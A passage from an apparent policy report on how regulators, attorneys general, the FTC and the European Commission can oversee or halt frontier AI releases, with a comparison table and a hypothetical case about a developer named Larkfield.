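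In 2019, the FTC used a settlement to change how Facebook's board oversaw privacy. Facebook had broken an earlier privacy order, so it paid $5 billion and had to create a privacy committee of independent directors. An outside assessor had to report to the committee every quarter, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not remove its members by himself. A similar order could require an AI developer's safety committee to receive audit reports before each release, but it might take years, since Facebook's settlement came seven years after the order it had broken.

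### Acting before a launch

A public authority has ordered a developer to cut off access to frontier models at least once. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, told Anthropic to block foreign users from two models already in use, according to Fortune (2026). The order did not apply to users in the United States. It shows that the federal government can act faster than a lawsuit, and without involving the board, when it sees a threat to national security.

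| Authority | Stopping a release | Punishing afterwards | Reach into the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | By asking a judge for an injunction | Civil penalties | OpenAI's nonprofit directors, through charity law |
| Delaware's attorney general | By asking a judge to enforce the charity's purpose | Through the same courts | OpenAI's nonprofit directors |
| New York's attorney general, from 2027 | No ban on dangerous releases in the RAISE Act | Up to $3 million per violation | None specific |
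| European Commission | By restricting or withdrawing a model, usually after launch | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Oversight role in the voluntary Code |
| FTC | By seeking an order against a deceptive or unfair practice | Mainly for breaking an earlier order | Possible in a settlement, as at Facebook |
| White House, under the Accord | No | No | Not specified |

Alabama and Delaware have so far only demanded information from OpenAI, though both could sue later.

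The main obstacle to stopping Larkfield's launch would be that the authorities didn't know about the filters. The memo of 20 May goes to the directors, and no authority in the table has a right to see it before 1 June. California and the EU would normally receive their reports at about the time of the launch, after the company had decided. An attorney general could seek an emergency injunction between 20 May and 1 June, but only if an employee or director told him about the filters, and he would then have to convince a judge that the launch would break the law.
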